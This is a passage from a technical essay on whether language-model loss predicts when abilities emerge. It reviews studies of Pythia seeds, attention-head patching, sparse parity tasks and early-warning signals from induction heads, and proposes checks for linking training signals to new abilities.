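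Liu and colleagues worked with masked language models and artificial text, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The differences between models were clearest near that minimum. Du and colleagues reply that today's language models are far from it, and that they tested models by prompting alone, whereas Liu and colleagues trained a new output layer for each task, and sometimes the rest of the model too. This defence is reasonable, because two models at the minimum give the same probabilities to ordinary text and so should respond in the same way to a prompt that resembles it. Liu and colleagues' models differed in how useful their internal representations were for further training.

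The models with better results also tended to have flatter minima, where changing the parameters raises the loss less on average. Liu and colleagues measured flatness with the trace of the Hessian. The loss value doesn't show how flat a minimum is, so a developer who wants to predict how well a model will respond to later training may need to measure curvature too.

Berti and colleagues cite a more realistic case, in which Elhady and other researchers continued pre-training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to teach it Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version trained only on the new language, and the other on a mixture that included 20% English. The two versions ended with almost identical perplexity in the new language, but their accuracy on multiple-choice tests in that language differed by up to 7 points. In Basque, the version trained with English improved by 8 points between steps 2,000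 and 4,000, while the other never improved substantially.

Within the first 2,000 steps, the version without English lost nearly all its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, as measured by a test made only of symbols and numbers. The version with English kept over 94% of that ability. Measuring the loss only on Basque text could not reveal this difference.

Berti and colleagues go too far in saying that this result directly contradicts Du and colleagues, who claim only that equal loss means equal performance when the training data is the same. The two versions trained on different data, and measuring loss on English text as well might have distinguished them. However, Elhady and colleagues also restored the missing improvement without any English, by using a moving average of the model's parameters during training. If that model had the same perplexity in Basque as the one that failed,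 it would be a counterexample to Du and colleagues' claim, since both models had seen the same data.

Berti and colleagues also argue that Du and colleagues found only a correlation, and that loss and abilities probably share a common cause. This matters little if a developer repeats the same recipe with a larger model, but it matters a lot if they lower the average loss another way, such as by adding easy, repetitive text to the training mix.

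### Abilities that depend on later training

Researchers can't locate a threshold until someone has trained a model past it. To predict it earlier, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned models that performed at chance on a task, training them further on examples of that task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a lower level of general capability than models that only see a few examples in a prompt. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data, fitted a formula for how far this point moves, and used it to predict when models would start to beat chance without fine-tuning.

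They tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical). In some cases, they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That could be enough warning for the next model in a series, but a developer planning a hundredfold increase in compute would need to extrapolate much further.

These results also suggest that a model with a loss above 2.2 nats may perform at chance on GSM8K when prompted and still be able to learn the task from a modest number of examples. Du and colleagues tested pre-trained models by prompting them, and they note that instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) can improve performance on both MMLU and GSM8K. An ability could therefore become available to users at a higher loss than the threshold for the pre-trained model.

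Later training often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well instead of training it to predict existing text. The pre-training loss is fixed by the time this starts, so two copies of the same checkpoint can end up with quite different abilities despite having the same pre-training loss. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because the loss could rise due to a change in the model's writing style even while the model gets better at mathematics.

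Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of several thousand open models, which found that test results differed significantly between models with and without post-training, but not between those that had undergone fine-tuning, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The models also differed in size and training data, so the study can't show how much any one method would add to a particular checkpoint.

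A developer can fine-tune a checkpoint on the task to find out what later training could add. Success shows that the model can learn to do the task with further training, although the fine-tuning itself may have taught it part of the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the model can't learn the task, because more examples or a better method might have worked.

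## Testing whether a loss or gradient signal tracks an ability

A drop in loss on a group of tokens, or a group of gradients that change together, is only a possible sign of a new ability. Five checks can confirm or reject it. They work best in this order, starting with the direct test, because it identifies the change in ability that the signal has to match.

1. Test the ability directly. Write prompts that a model can answer only if it has the ability, decide beforehand what counts as success, and run the prompts on every checkpoint.
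2. Repeat over seeds. If ten seeds gain the ability at ten different steps and the signal appears in the same order, chance is a poor explanation, since two unrelated orders of ten match once in 3.6 million times. Two orders of three match once in six. (A change in the learning rate can still affect every seed at the same step.)
3. Save checkpoints densely around the event. If the signal and the ability both change between two checkpoints, nobody can tell which came first. A developer can go back to the last checkpoint before the event and resume with the same data, saving every ten or twenty steps.
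4. Include a control ability. It should use the same kind of prompt but not need the suspected mechanism. If both abilities appear together, the signal may only reflect general improvement.
5. Intervene on the suspected mechanism. Install it early, block it or remove it, and see whether the ability changes too.

### Four prompts and ten seeds

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* applies several of these checks to public models. It covers five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Each of its four tasks is a single prompt:

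| Task | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|
| Copying | The last token of a string that the prompt has already shown once (after "1 … 9 1 … 8", the answer is "9") |
| In-context repetition | "tion" after "atten", when the whole word came earlier |
| Pattern completion | The next number in a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | "Mary" rather than "John", when John is the one giving something |

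The ability counts as having emerged if the right token is the model's most probable next token at the end of training. If it is, the researchers find the first successful checkpoint by binary search. They test the middle checkpoint, keep the half of training that must contain the change, and repeat. This takes about eight tests instead of 154.

Larger models succeeded earlier on average, and in more seeds. In-context repetition came early even in small models, but some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string. Indirect object identification was often missing from most seeds even at about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). The researchers attribute the differences between seeds to initialization, but the Pythia runs can't establish that because *PolyPythias* changed both the initial parameters and the composition of the batches.

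In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump. But a plot of probability can hide early progress. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is invisible on an axis from 0 to 1, although the loss falls from 9.2 nats to 4.6. Most checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks.

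Using single prompts is a more serious limitation. The researchers found that a model could start solving different prompts for the same task at different times, and they speculate that it learns separately how to copy and when to copy. They also trained some 160-million-parameter models themselves and tested them every ten steps. In-context repetition emerged within 5,000 steps, but no run had solved the copying prompt by then, although induction heads should help with both. The step at which a model solves one prompt therefore doesn't show when it learns to copy in general. Since 9 also follows 8 in counting, it would help here too to have a control prompt with a different first string, which would show whether the model was copying or counting.

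Binary search works only if a model keeps an ability once it has it. If a model has the ability from step 20,000 to step 60,000 and then loses it, it fails the test at the final checkpoint, so the search never starts and the model is counted as never having learned the ability. The researchers say they checked this assumption and it held. On other measures, though, small Pythia models get worse. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that the strongest induction score in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Testing a prompt on every checkpoint would remove the need for the assumption and take little compute.

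### Patching attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what changed when an ability emerged, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one before it:

1. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and save every head's attention weights.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but force one head to use the weights from the later checkpoint. Everything else, including the information the head carries forward, still comes from the earlier checkpoint.
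3. Record how much the probability of the right token changes, and repeat for every head.
4. Discard heads whose attention to the first token increased at every position. Such heads are probably becoming "attention sinks", which put their attention on the first token whatever the prompt contains.
5. Force the 16 remaining heads with the largest effects to use the later weights, all at once.

Patching these heads recovered most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and patching more heads recovered more of it. In the copying task, two of the heads had gone from nearly uniform attention to attending mainly to one token, the previous token for one head and the token to copy for the other. In the task with Mary and John, one head put a lot of its attention on "John" before the ability emerged and most of it on "Mary" afterwards.

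This patching result is much better evidence than a signal and an ability changing at the same point in training. It suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information and mainly failed to attend to the right tokens. Removing heads, as Olsson and colleagues did, tests whether a model needs them, while patching tests whether their new attention patterns are enough to produce the ability.

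The result needs a stricter comparison, however. The researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the right answer and then measured the effect on the same answer, so some improvement was likely anyway. They could instead choose heads using one prompt, patch them on another, and compare the result with patching 16 random heads. They did check how many of the top 16 heads two copying prompts shared in the 410-million-parameter models. The average was about six, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance, but it ranged from two to ten across seeds.

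Some of the improvement that the paper credits to attention could also come from other parts of the later model, because the patched attention weights depend on all the layers below the head in that checkpoint. For example, earlier layers may already have identified John as the giver before the head attends to "Mary".

### Learning a matrix one row at a time

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers also built a task that has one. Each example has 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three of the random bits, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A fixed matrix of zeros and ones specifies which three bits, with one row for each output. If the first row selects bits 2, 7 and 11, and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the first output is 0.

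Until the model learns a row, it can only guess that output, so its loss there is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Once it learns the row, the loss on that output is close to zero, and the average over the 16 outputs falls by 0.69/16 = 0.043 nats. In a one-layer transformer with eight heads, the average loss had long plateaus separated by sharp drops, and each drop corresponded to one row.

During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending roughly uniformly to attending to the bits in that row. The researchers tracked this with entropy, which measures how spread out the attention is. A head that attends equally to 16 positions has an entropy of ln 16, or 2.77 nats, compared with 1.10 nats for three positions. Models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

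The five checks are easy to carry out on this task. The loss on each output directly tests one small ability, and the other 15 outputs can serve as controls. The intervention added a multiple of the true matrix to every head's raw attention scores during training. The model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. With eight bits per row instead of three, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the intervention, but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it. A speed-up is unsurprising because the intervention shows the model where to look, but its size suggests that calculating the parity is easy compared with learning where to look.

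The paper proposes that larger models gain abilities earlier because they have more heads, each of which may find the right pattern. More heads did help in this task, but more layers made it harder, and models with eight or 12 layers couldn't solve it in 10,000 steps. Larger Pythia models generally have more layers as well as more heads, so the explanation is incomplete. The correct pattern in this task also depends only on position, whereas an induction head has to respond to the content of the text, and the paper acknowledges that induction heads may work differently.

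### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Ten seeds may be too few if runs fall into separate groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs doing well, others badly, and few in between. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

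Training only one model at each size can make a gradual change in the success rate look abrupt. Suppose 40% of small models and 60% of larger ones succeed. A researcher who trains one of each has a 36% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, and a 16% chance of seeing the reverse. Ten seeds at each size are enough to show that some runs succeed and others fail. But if only one run in ten fails, ten seeds will include no failures 35% of the time.

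The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer. In a similar experiment, they took the 500-million-parameter model from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, reset its last attention layer and output layer in 80 different ways, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. With 10% exam questions, one group of runs scored near 0% on MMLU and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The MMLU loss also had two peaks across the 80 runs, but the training loss had a single smooth peak, so it couldn't show which runs had succeeded.

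These runs are not independent repeats of pre-training, because almost all the parameters came from the same finished model. The group near 0% had also not learned to answer with a valid letter, so the split mainly reflected the answer format. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence from small models trained from scratch on artificial English. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most of the 80 six-layer models, each trained with a different seed, scored 100% on new sentences that distinguished the rules, but some scored 0%.

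### Random dates or similar dates?

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, which dates each token by fitting a sigmoid to its loss, seems to contradict the finding that abilities emerge at random times. It reports that the same token's loss drops at a similar time, and with a similar shape, in runs with different seeds. The two papers measured quite different things:

| | Dates vary between seeds | Dates are similar between seeds |
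|---|---|---|
| Model size | 14 to 410 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Runs | Ten at each size | Three |
| Tokens | Answers to four prompts | Examples from validation text |
| Date | When the right token first becomes the most probable | The centre of the main drop in loss |
| Evidence | A date for each successful run | Example curves, with no statistic |

Both claims could be true of the same data. Suppose three tokens have typical learning times of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and each seed multiplies these times by anything from 0.7 to 1.4. The model always learns the tokens in the same order, and their learning times are highly correlated between seeds on a log scale, but the last token's learning time ranges from 70,000 to 140,000 steps. Learning times would therefore look stable to a researcher comparing the three tokens and random to one comparing seeds on the last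 token.

Model size is probably not the main explanation. Chang and colleagues used models with 124 million parameters, well within the range of sizes where the Pythia dates varied, yet the tokens' ages of acquisition had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. Size may still matter for harder prompts, since larger Pythia models solved them in more seeds.

The choice of tokens probably matters more. Chang and colleagues found that models learn more frequent tokens earlier, so much of that 0.84 may come from every run learning common words first. They also found that tokens learned later varied more between runs, and an answer that depends on a rare skill is likely to be learned late. *PolyPythias* provides further evidence that results on single prompts vary more between runs than averages do. Final accuracy was similar across most seeds, but on two science tests, different seeds' answers to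 individual questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The criterion could also distinguish runs with the same loss curve. Suppose the loss on the right answer falls from 5 nats to 1 at step 20,000 in two runs, so its probability ends at 0.37 in both. If the most probable wrong answer has a probability of 0.30 in the first run and 0.40 in the second, the ability emerges only in the first run. But in the Pythia runs plotted in the sparse-attention paper, the right answer's probability jumped just as it became the most probable token. Both criteria would place emergence at similar steps in those runs, so the criterion is unlikely to explain all the variation.

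Someone could test most of this with the 50 existing Pythia runs, which have about 7,700 checkpoints:

1. Choose answers to many prompts for each ability, random tokens from ordinary text, and a matched set of ordinary tokens with the same frequency and typical learning time as the answers.
2. At every checkpoint, record the probability of the right token and of the most probable wrong one.
3. Date every token by both criteria.
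4. Measure how much the log of each token's date varies between seeds, separately for each model size.

If answers vary more than random tokens but no more than matched ones, rarity and late learning explain the difference. If they vary more than matched tokens too, the abilities are less predictable. If the variation shrinks when the researcher changes the criterion for the same tokens, the criterion is responsible. If it shrinks steadily as models grow, model size is responsible. Someone would have to train more seeds at 1.5 billion parameters to extend the comparison to that size. I expect the choice of tokens to explain most of the difference.

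### Hidden progress and early warning

A signal that changes at the same time as an ability can help explain it, but a developer who wants a warning needs one that changes earlier. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model can make steady progress before its loss or accuracy improves. The paper trained networks to find the parity of a few bits in a longer string, which is the same kind of problem as a single row of the matrix above. Knowing only some of those bits gives no information about the parity, so partial knowledge does not improve accuracy. For most networks, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly.

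Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the gradient contains a small signal from the relevant bits, which training gradually amplifies. In one idealized network, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time before the solution appears. The timing of the runs also suggests that training doesn't find the bits by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, which never happened in a million trials, and runs that started from the same parameters but saw different batches took similar amounts of time.

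In 2023, Nanda and colleagues looked for similar progress measures in models that grok, meaning they suddenly start to generalize after their training loss has converged. The training loss can't signal this change in advance, so researchers have to track hidden progress instead. That works only if they know what to measure and how often that measure gives false alarms.

Howe tested this for induction heads, using two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. The warning came when a head in the first layer started attending to the previous token, which is the first step of the induction circuit. The ability counted as present when the model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests. In 30 runs that differed only in seed, this happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe also chose, with hindsight, the loss threshold that gave the best warning:

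| Signal | Rank correlation with the date of the ability | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The loss ranked the runs just as well, but it gave almost no warning, and in at least one run it crossed the threshold after the ability had appeared. A high correlation between seeds therefore doesn't make a signal useful for prediction.

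To look for false alarms, Howe trained ten models on text without repetition, which gave them no reason to learn induction, and five with only one layer, which can't form the circuit. None of them triggered the alarm. But in a second artificial language, where looking at the previous token helped with ordinary prediction, the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. It worked again when Howe also required an early improvement in predicting repeated text. This combined alarm gave a median warning of 1,900 steps and no false alarms in the same ten models. (With only ten models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.)

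Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the amount of warning. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after about 84% of the steps it took for the ability to appear, so an alarm at step 10,000 would put the ability at about step 11,900. Howe tested this rule on five more runs at a new learning rate, and it held in all five.

These are tiny models in a single-author study, but public models show the same order of events. In Pythia, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when the induction score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93. This method works because researchers know the parts of the induction circuit and the order in which they form. They don't know this for most abilities, so they have no comparable early part to monitor.

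More general measurements have given less useful warnings. *PolyPythias* used parameter statistics, such as overall magnitude, to assign every checkpoint to one of five states. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs went through unusual states long before their test scores fell. But predicting final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and the prediction was about whether a run would do badly overall, not when it would gain a particular ability.

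A signal can fail in three ways, and different checks catch them:

| Failure | Example | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal without ability | Previous-token heads formed in all ten models that couldn't learn induction | Test the ability directly, and include models that can't learn it |
| Ability without signal | The training loss of 80 Qwen runs had one peak, but only some runs had learned to answer exam questions | Test every seed, and measure the loss on the answers |
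| Right signal at the wrong time | The training loss ranked 30 runs almost perfectly but gave only 50 steps of warning | Save dense checkpoints, and report the warning time along with the correlation |
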